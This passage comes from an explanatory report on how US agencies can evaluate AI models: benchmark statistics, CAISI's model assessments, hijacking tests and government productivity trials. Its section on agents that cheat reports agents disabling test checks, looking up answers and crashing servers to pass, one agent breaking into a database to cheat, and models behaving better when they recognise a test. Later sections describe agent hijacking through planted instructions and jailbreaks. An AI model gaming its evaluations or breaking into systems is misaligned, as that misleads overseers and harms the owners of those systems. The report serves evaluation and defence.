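The models may still differ even if the interval includes zero. If they cost the same, Model A is still the better choice after 200 letters. If Model A costs twice as much, the choice is harder, because the extra money might buy nothing or 8 points. On a million letters a year, a 4-point difference comes to 40,000 summaries, so paying staff to prepare a few hundred more test letters is probably worth it.

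When an agency compares many models, the top score also tends to overstate how well that model performs. If ten models all had a true score of 84% and their errors were unrelated, the best of them would score about 88% on 200 letters by luck alone. Errors on shared letters are usually related, which makes the effect smaller, but an agency choosing among many models on USAi should still retest the winner on fresh letters before relying on its score.

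### What the margin of error leaves out

Adding letters to the test reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias that pushes every result in the same direction. A very narrow confidence interval around a biased score can be more misleading than a wide one because it makes the score look more reliable.

**Questions seen in training.** Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, including pages where benchmarks are published, so a model may have seen the questions, or even the answers, before the test. Evaluators call this training-data contamination. If a model has memorised a fifth of a benchmark and would get 80% of the rest right, it scores 84% instead of 80%. That difference is as large as the gap between Models A and B. Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops.

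A more dependable remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched AITE, a testing programme that uses data models have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It is starting with models that interpret images as well as text. The benefits agency has an advantage because its case files were never public. Federal purchasing rules also call for tests on data hidden from the vendor. But the letters may not stay secret, because every test sends them to the company's model. The agency therefore needs terms that stop the company from keeping them for training, and it should replace some of them from time to time.

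**A benchmark may not match the agency's work.** Generalized accuracy refers to questions like those in the benchmark. For example, Model A might summarise 95% of routine letters correctly but only 60% of appeals, while Model B manages 88% and 84%. On a benchmark with nine routine letters for every appeal, Model A scores higher, with 91.5% to Model B's 87.6%. In an office where half the letters are appeals, Model B is more accurate, with 86% to Model A's 77.5%. If that office relied on the benchmark, it would choose the less accurate model, even though the marking and statistics were correct.

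A benchmark can also leave out the failure that matters most. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, tested whether several language models would steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, NFHA argued that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect such discrimination. It concluded that evaluators make their most consequential choices at the start, when they define what to measure. The letter does not report how often the models steered buyers, so it is poor evidence about the size of the problem. But its argument about benchmarks does not depend on those figures, because a test that never varies the buyer's race cannot detect steering by race, however many questions it has.

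Accuracy also counts all errors equally. The Princeton researchers recommended that evaluators report worst cases and the severity of failures alongside the average. For the benefits agency, a letter that omits a claimant's middle name and one that omits the deadline for an appeal would each count as one failure. The agency could record the two kinds of error separately with almost no extra work. NIST has since begun work on fitting tests to particular uses, and in August 2026 it asked for comments on a draft titled *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*.

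**Errors in automatic grading.** Suppose the grading software wrongly rejects 5% of Model A's good summaries because their dates are in an unexpected format. Model A's score drops from 86% to 81.7%, just below Model B's. An error that affected both models equally would affect the ranking less, but it would still distort the scores.

Answer keys can be wrong too. The Princeton group found errors in the grading of τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The group was measuring how well agents could predict their own failures, and errors in the key made agents that were confident and correct look overconfident. After the group removed tasks with known errors, almost every agent's score on this measure improved.

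NFHA used automated scoring in its housing test but also had people audit the raw data. They found invented facts and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warned about relying on another company's model to judge answers, because the company may withdraw it. If an agency then switches to a new model, it can't safely compare new scores with old ones unless it rescores some of the old answers with the new model.

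### Agents that cheat

Tests of agents can also go wrong because an agent can use its tools to get around the task. In December 2025, CAISI published a study of how often this had happened in its own evaluations. According to NIST, CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that invalidates the result. The definition is based on the evaluator's intentions, and CAISI did not try to determine whether a model understood that it was breaking a rule.

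CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, an agent finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the internet. Unlike training-data contamination, this can happen even if the questions are newer than the model. In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the scoring software without doing the job. For example, under the benefits agency's rule, a summary passes if it contains every listed fact, so a model could pass every time by copying out the whole letter.

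CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool to search them. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three language models read each transcript along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average was at least 5. Staff then checked every successful case by hand.

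| Benchmark | What the agent had to do | How agents cheated | Runs passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles to find a secret string | Looked up the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in real software | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in real software | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
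| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Exploit a particular software flaw | Crashed the server by overloading it | 4.8% |

The rates on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are too low to matter for most comparisons, but the 4.8% rate on CVE-Bench could create the whole gap between Models A and B if only one of them used the loophole. Several models exploited the same few tasks, which suggests that the design of those tasks was largely responsible. All the figures are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed cases. The table is also not a reliable guide to which kind of test is most vulnerable, because CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, and the models and numbers of runs differed between benchmarks. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing had tried to guess a secret string on Cybench at least once, and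 none succeeded.

Other testers found larger effects around the same time. CAISI's *Background* to the study reports that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more. CAISI's low rates come from models of 2025 and earlier, so it is risky to assume they still hold. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* recounts that in 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's production database to cheat on an evaluation.

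In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts routinely, with models doing the first pass and people checking what they flag. CAISI found that its reviewer models became more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. It also recommends closing the loopholes that allow cheating. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in its cybersecurity tests it allows agents only to install software packages and visit approved sites. Testers can also hide some scoring checks from the agent and delete files that give away answers.

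The instructions given to agents also need care. CAISI discovered that it had never told agents not to look up Cybench solutions. On CVE-Bench, its ban on outside information was so broad that it ruled out reading the target's source code, which a human security researcher would normally do. CAISI now tries to state only the rules it will enforce, and suggests marking a run as failed if the agent breaks one. It also wants benchmark designers to specify which tools and what internet access an agent should have. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and found this out only by reading their transcripts.

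For the benefits agency, these checks would start with the test copy of the case file. If the file still contains the caseworker's final decision, an agent can read the answer there, and its score will not measure how it would handle a new claim. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it does at work, which would make its safety score too high. To avoid this problem, the 2026 study *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used transcripts of real coding sessions instead of staged scenarios.

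## What CAISI's published assessments of models have found

CAISI has published at least five assessments of named models since September 2025, all Chinese, with American models for comparison. USAi does not appear to offer any of the Chinese models, so the scores are of little direct use to an agency choosing a model there. CAISI's methods are more useful, especially its unpublished test tasks, its cost comparisons and its tests of whether an AI agent follows instructions hidden in an email.

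The Chinese models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone can download, run or alter it.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model on nine benchmarks with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three American ones: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The scores are percentages, such as the share of answers that were correct or of attack stages completed.

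| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
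| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

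CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. It judged the model to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

All five models scored at least 95% on the mathematics tests, so those results barely distinguish them. On the software tests, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Training on public test questions could explain part of why the gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified. But PortBench also involves a different and apparently harder task, so the two scores are not enough to determine how much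 such training contributed.

CAISI had seen a similar pattern two months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro performing about as well as American models that were two months old, but CAISI's evaluation (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. An agency can take the same precaution by writing down its tests and pass marks before it runs any model.

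The settings mattered too. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The latest of the five assessments covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. CAISI tested it jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and published the results a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The institutes said they could run only a selection of tests because of how they had to host the model.

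*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models. It gained full control of a target in none of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes took this as evidence that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given access, but the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

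ExploitBench scores from the two July assessments are hard to combine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24.4% in the second. Its standard error of 0.9 points doesn't readily explain that difference, so the setup had probably changed. The best American score rose much more, from 57.2% to an average of 76.2%, but the institutes did not name the American models in the second assessment, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from newer models.

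### What "eight months behind" means

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It based this estimate on ability ratings, which it calculated with a statistical method like the one in NIST AI 800-3. On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

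The method assumes that a model with a higher rating is more likely to solve every task. But Opus 4.6, which has a higher rating (999) than V4 Pro, scored lower on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience. The differences were at most five points, and some may be due to chance. They still show why an agency shouldn't choose a model for reading letters based on a rating built from tests of hacking, coding, science, puzzles and mathematics.

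The ratings are better suited to tracking competition between countries, as CAISI intended. Other evidence also suggests that Chinese developers have been catching up in hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that UK AISI found the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during 2026.

### Cost per solved task

Companies charge for the text a model reads and writes, so a model with low prices can still be expensive if it writes a lot. CAISI therefore compares the cost of running two models on benchmark tasks that both solve. In September 2025, it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

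The cost comparison had largely reversed by May 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more across the seven. CAISI gave no cost figures for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

The wide range matters more to an agency than the overall winner, because which model is cheaper depends on the job. At the prices CAISI used, V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. A benefits agency that wanted 300-token summaries of a million 3,000-token letters would pay about $6,300 for V4 Pro and $3,600 for GPT-5.4 mini, if neither model wrote anything else. The American model is cheaper here because the job involves far more input than output.

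CAISI's comparison counts only tasks that both models solve, so it leaves out the cost of failures. The agency would have to add the cost of the time its staff spend on bad summaries. If GPT-5.4 mini made 1,000 more serious errors than V4 Pro, and each took a caseworker five minutes to correct at $40 an hour, the corrections would cost about $3,300 and eliminate the saving.

### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

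An AI agent receives its user's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, so it can follow text in a document as if it were the user's instruction. In agent hijacking, an attacker exploits this by hiding an instruction in an email, file or web page, and the agent carries it out with whatever tools and permissions it has.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation found that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. NIST's summary gives the ratio without the underlying rates. An agency would need both, because a model that is 12 times worse than a rival could fail in 1% of cases or in 60%.

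By 2026 CAISI was testing models' resistance to hijacking with a private benchmark called HijackEval. It runs each model as an office assistant with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and hides attacks in them. From 31 publicly known attacks, CAISI picked the one that worked best against each model on a practice set, then measured it on a separate set of scenarios. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used software that searches for new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

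The second test was necessary because resistance to known attacks can be misleading. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes CAISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models of its time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks aimed at that model, and the strongest succeeded in 81%. The model is long out of date, but an agency that tests only with published attacks may still learn little beyond whether the developer has seen them.

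Attackers can also try more than once. When CAISI repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked, so the attacks must have failed consistently in some scenarios and worked only some of the time in others. A benefits agency should allow for repeated attempts because an attacker can keep sending it letters.

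The average also hid differences in how much harm each attack could do. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. At the benefits agency, a hijacked model would be a nuisance if it marked a claim as urgent, but it would cause a serious breach if it emailed a case file to a stranger.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts in the public competition, which was run by the security company Gray Swan. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. An agency therefore has good reason to compare how well models resist attack, and to limit what an agent can do even if it picks the best one.

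### Dangerous requests and DualChem

CAISI also tests whether models help with requests that could lead to serious harm. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks and had no overtly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

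DualChem is a chemistry benchmark that focuses on requests whose purpose is unclear. Scale AI built it under a research agreement signed with CAISI in February 2025, and government specialists helped decide its scope and question types (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Experts prepared 600 questions about procedures that could be used for legitimate research or for a weapon, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

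Scale tested about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). High accuracy on this test also carries a risk, because correct answers help people making weapons as much as they help students.

More worryingly, the models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' ratings, and the models usually answered even after recognising that a question could have a harmful use. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected refusals to become more common as risk rose and benefit fell, but found no such relationship. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a separate benchmark of 430 hacking tasks with three phases each, also found that models did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

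Few caseworkers will ask about chemical synthesis, but a model's failure to act on what it recognises could also matter in an office. If the benefits agency tells its model to flag ambiguous letters and leave them for a person, the model might flag a letter and still summarise it confidently. DualChem can't show how often that would happen with letters, but it is a good reason to test whether the model leaves flagged letters for a person.

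### Objections to the comparisons

Political officials have sometimes described the assessments with much less care than CAISI took in testing. When the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's later findings on cost and hijacking were more favourable to Chinese models, so a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it.

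Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, criticised CAISI for no longer publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) pointed out that the AI Action Plan asks CAISI to study Chinese models for both and to publish the results "as appropriate". In December 2025, for example, CAISI reported that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The three 2026 assessments contain no such results, and CAISI does not appear to have explained the change.

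Outside testers have partly filled the gap. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese and other models for the testing company Vals AI, and found that some Chinese models readily criticised the Chinese government. Language affected CAISI's earlier results, so a US agency that receives letters in Spanish should test its model in Spanish.

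Khanna also asked about press reports that CAISI was blocked from publishing some assessments. If the reports are right, the published results may be a selected set. CAISI commits to its benchmarks in advance, which prevents it from picking favourable tests within an assessment but doesn't stop anyone from withholding a whole assessment.

For the GLM-5.2 capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block certain topics, to measure the most the models could do. For the security tests, it turned those safeguards on to match what the public can use. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, as someone might run them on their own servers. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but the American models' capability and security scores come from different configurations. The safeguards probably make little difference to office work,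 which seldom triggers them, but they could make a large difference to an agency's cybersecurity team.

In its cost comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two models were fairly close in ability, with GPT-5.4 mini rated 749 and V4 Pro rated 800. But a model with a higher price per token can be cheaper per task if it uses far fewer tokens, so the filter may have removed the cheapest American option.

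### What a federal buyer can use

The assessments include some results for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but their score tables include none from Google. All three companies are on USAi. None of the benchmarks tests how well a model summarises correspondence, answers questions about agency rules or fills in forms. PortBench is probably the best match with federal work, because many agencies want to move old software to a newer programming language. An agency would still need to try the models on its own code.

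Results from hijacking tests should carry over to other agencies better than accuracy scores do. CAISI developed its 2025 attacks for a simulated office, but the attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems. In the Gray Swan competition, some attack families worked across many models and settings. If CAISI helped GSA run HijackEval on every model on USAi, the results would be useful to most agencies that deploy agents. Each agency would still have to test its own system, because the damage depends on which tools and records the agent can reach.

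DualChem is a possible template for new federal benchmarks, in which government experts define the problem, a contractor builds the test, and model developers don't see the questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the process in any field the government cares about, though Scale has an interest in saying so because it sells such work. The first benchmark took 20 months from the signing of the agreement to publication, and an agency's shortlist of models would be out of date by then. A benefits agency can measure a summarising tool's errors on the agency's own letters much sooner.

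## Trials with workers and records of use

A model can make few errors on a test and still help its users little. Caseworkers at the benefits agency might reread every letter because they don't trust the summaries, or trust the summaries so much that they don't notice when one leaves out an appeal deadline. An accuracy score doesn't show either problem, so the agency also has to study what its staff achieve with the tool.

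In March, GSA and CAISI promised hands-on tests in federal workflows and measurement after deployment, both of which could help with this. The tests could include a trial that compares people working with the tool to others working without it. The measurement would rely mainly on records of ordinary use, such as how many letters each office handles and how often its staff open a summary.

A trial is much better at establishing cause if a lottery decides who gets the tool. The two groups then differ only by chance in skill, workload and enthusiasm, so a large difference in results probably comes from the tool. Records cost less to collect, cover months of work and include awkward cases that a trial's designers might leave out. But staff who take up a new tool early may already be the quickest in the office, and in a simple comparison their speed would look like an effect of the tool. An agency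 can get much of the benefit of both methods by giving out access by lottery and then comparing the two groups' ordinary records.

### Choosing the comparison, the tasks and the measures

Evaluators use "uplift" to mean the difference an AI system makes to what a person achieves. On 24 November 2026, CAISI asked for comments on NIST SP 2400-801, its first public draft on measuring uplift, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so agencies won't have a final version before then.

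Security researchers usually ask how much uplift a model gives to someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a network. DualChem doesn't measure this, since it scores a model's answers, not what a person could do with them. An office manager wants to know how much more good work the staff get done with a model's help. On 27 March 2026, NIST wrote that a new research collaboration would inform advice on measuring "workforce or productivity uplift". A list of tasks in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) also includes measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in particular fields.

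Productivity is hard to define, and NIST's open research questions include how to measure "AI-driven productivity" in different fields. At the benefits agency, it could mean letters read per hour, claims decided per week or correct decisions per dollar. A tool that produces fast but careless summaries would raise the number of letters read per hour but might lower the number of correct decisions per dollar.

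The agency also has to decide what to compare the tool with. NAAIMES describes uplift studies as measuring whether AI meaningfully improves a user's ability to carry out tasks relative to a "status quo". By late 2026, the status quo in a federal office may well include a chatbot. If the agency is deciding whether to replace that chatbot, the comparison group should keep using it. Taking it away would probably exaggerate the new tool's benefit, because people who have come to rely on a chatbot may be slower without it than they were before they had it. If the agency is deciding whether to pay for AI at all, it needs a comparison group that works without AI, and staff who haven't used AI yet will make the comparison fairer.

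The agency could draw the trial's letters at random from last year's files, so that handwritten letters and appeals turn up as often as they do in real work. Timing should run until the caseworker has finished with the letter, because stopping when the summary appears would leave out the time spent checking it. Experienced staff should look for serious errors without knowing which caseworkers had the tool. The caseworkers will know, which may make them try harder or complain more, and no design fully removes that problem.

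Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found difficulties at every stage, from design to interpretation. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of standard tasks and infrastructure that tracks model versions. Both would suit federal offices. Several agencies handle letters, meeting notes and requests for records, and a common set of tasks would let them compare results. A company may also update its model halfway through a trial, and an agency that doesn't know which version each caseworker used can't tell whether the results apply to the model it is about to buy.

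### How many people a trial needs

Suppose caseworkers take 60 minutes on average to deal with a letter, and the agency wants to know whether the tool cuts this to 54. Times vary a lot because some letters are long and some caseworkers are slow. Say the standard deviation, a measure of that spread, is 20 minutes. If each person handles one letter, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

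Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the difference the agency wants to detect. The first $z$ is 1.96, which corresponds to the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The second is 0.84, which gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. So

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{6^2} \approx 175$$

or about 350 people in all. The required number depends on the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the size of the trial.

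| What changes | People needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: a fall of 6 minutes, one letter each | 175 in each group |
| The fall is 10 minutes | 63 in each group |
| The fall is 3 minutes | 698 in each group |
| Only 80% of the people given the tool use it | 273 in each group |
| Each person handles ten letters | 96 in each group |
| Each person handles one letter with the tool and one without | 88 in total |

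If a fifth of the people given the tool ignore it and gain nothing, the average saving in their group falls from 6 minutes to 4.8. Leaving them out of the analysis would undo the random assignment, because people who ignore a tool may differ from the rest in speed or caseload.

The last two rows assume that half of the variance in times comes from differences between caseworkers and half from differences between letters. Giving each caseworker more letters averages out only the differences between letters, so even with unlimited letters the trial would need 88 caseworkers in each group. An evaluator who had 18 caseworkers in each group handle ten letters each, and treated each group's 180 results as independent, would report far too small a margin of error.

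A trial in which each caseworker works both with and without the tool needs the fewest participants, because it compares caseworkers with themselves. Half should start with the tool and half without, since people speed up with practice, and nobody should see the same letter twice. This design works well for a self-contained task such as reading a letter, but badly if the tool changes how people work for weeks afterwards.

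A trial with enough people to measure time savings may still be too small to detect an increase in serious errors. Suppose 2% of letters handled without the tool lead to a serious error, and the tool doubles this to 4%. The agency would need about 1,140 letters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A trial with 175 people in each group, each handling one letter, could easily find a real time saving but miss the doubling of serious errors. Ten letters each would probably be enough, provided that a few careless people didn't make most of the errors.

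Small agencies may not have 350 caseworkers, or even 88. GSA could help by running one trial across several agencies that do similar work, randomizing separately within each one. This would be a good use of CAISI's advice on method.

### What government trials have found

The British government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, in several large trials in 2024 and 2025. The models have improved a great deal since, so the reported savings are out of date, but the trials still show what different kinds of evidence can establish.

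| Trial | Staff or licences | Dates | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | 20,000 | October to December 2024 | Users reported saving 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | Three months from October 2024 | Small time savings, no evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | October 2024 to March 2025 | Savings of 19 minutes a day |

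Each organisation in the largest trial committed to at least 1,000 licences, according to Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Most switched off Copilot's internet access, so the results mainly concern a tool working from internal documents. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* cites a calculation that saving 26 minutes a day would amount to 13 working days a year. It also reports that 80% of participants adopted the tool and 82% would not want to go back to working without it.

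The 26 minutes is the staff's own estimate of the time they saved, according to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*. It comes to about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Staff had to guess how long the day's work would have taken without Copilot, and people are often poor at this, particularly for a task they did only once. Someone may remember the report that Copilot drafted in two minutes and forget the half hour spent correcting it. The finding that 82% wanted to keep the tool is more reliable, because people know what they want. It is good evidence that staff liked Copilot, but it doesn't show what the public got for the money, which an agency also has to know.

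The Department for Business and Trade gave M365 Copilot licences to 1,000 UK-based staff. Its evaluation identified groups who might benefit more than others (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). Copilot saved the most time on written tasks but made some others slower, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). The department found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity.

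People can save time without producing more. A caseworker who saves five minutes on each of five letters may not have a long enough stretch free to start another claim. If every claim also has to wait three weeks for a medical report, claimants get their decisions no sooner. Staff may also use the time to do the same work more carefully, which a count of finished claims would miss. This trial found no evidence that productivity rose, which is a good reason not to count minutes saved as extra output. Productivity may still have risen, since a modest gain is hard to detect among 1,000 people doing many different jobs.

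The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a stronger study because it included a comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, published in January 2026, surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 staff without the licensed version about their jobs, their experience with AI and their work. It also used staff interviews and econometric analysis, which can adjust for recorded differences between the groups. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reported that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day and that 73% said the quality of their work had improved. The trial focused on central office staff, so its results provide little evidence about the department's frontline work with claimants.

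The department did not assign licences at random, had no measurements from before the trial and relied on what staff reported, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* (2026). Statistical adjustment can correct for age or job grade if the survey records them, but not for unrecorded differences such as enthusiasm, which would matter if managers gave licences to their keenest staff. Without earlier measurements, the department couldn't check whether the users were already faster before the trial.

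The result also depends on who answered the survey. Users submitted 1,716 responses, equal to just under half of the staff in the trial. If the 19-minute figure applies only to those who responded, and everyone else saved no time, the average for the whole trial would be about 9 minutes. That is an extreme case, but people who had stopped using Copilot may have been less likely to fill in the survey.

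The trial was easily large enough for the Department for Work and Pensions to have detected a difference of about 2 minutes on the 60-minute task in the earlier example, if it had assigned licences by lottery and compared groups the size of those that answered the surveys. A lottery costs almost nothing when there are too few licences for everyone, and it would have improved the evidence more than thousands of extra survey responses. Its absence is more regrettable because the department wanted the research to inform decisions on investment, training and policy.

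The difference between the estimates of 26 and 19 minutes may not be due to the comparison group, because the two trials also covered different mixes of jobs and lasted different lengths of time. DWP also took part in the cross-government trial, so both figures may include some of the same people.

A British trial of AI coding assistants produced a much larger figure, 56 minutes saved a day. According to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, the evaluators warned that participants may have been too optimistic and that the savings they reported for separate tasks may have overlapped. For example, a developer might count the same ten minutes under both writing code and fixing it, so the total would include them twice. The evaluators still concluded that the assistants can increase productivity, but recommended better ways of measuring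 time.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) relied on opinions and experience from more than 2,000 participants in over 50 agencies for its own Copilot trial. According to DTA's *Evaluation findings*, the work included 17 focus groups, dozens of interviews and six evaluations by individual agencies. These methods are good for finding problems nobody thought to measure, though they give weak estimates of minutes saved. One participant worried that Copilot could leave staff without deep knowledge of their subjects. A three-month trial of task times would probably miss this, because the effect on work might take years to appear.

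Researchers outside government have measured output more directly. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes an experiment in which university-educated professionals wrote press releases, short reports and emails. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time than a group without AI, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. In another experiment, management consultants with AI developed ideas for new products. They completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work rated more than 40% better.

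These trials are much stronger evidence that AI can help with writing than users' satisfaction is, because the experimenters compared the finished work. But the tasks were short, and the participants didn't have to look up a claimant's history or answer for a mistake six months later. For a caseworker who spends a quarter of the day writing, a 40% saving in writing time would also come to only 10% of the day.

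### What USAi's records can reveal

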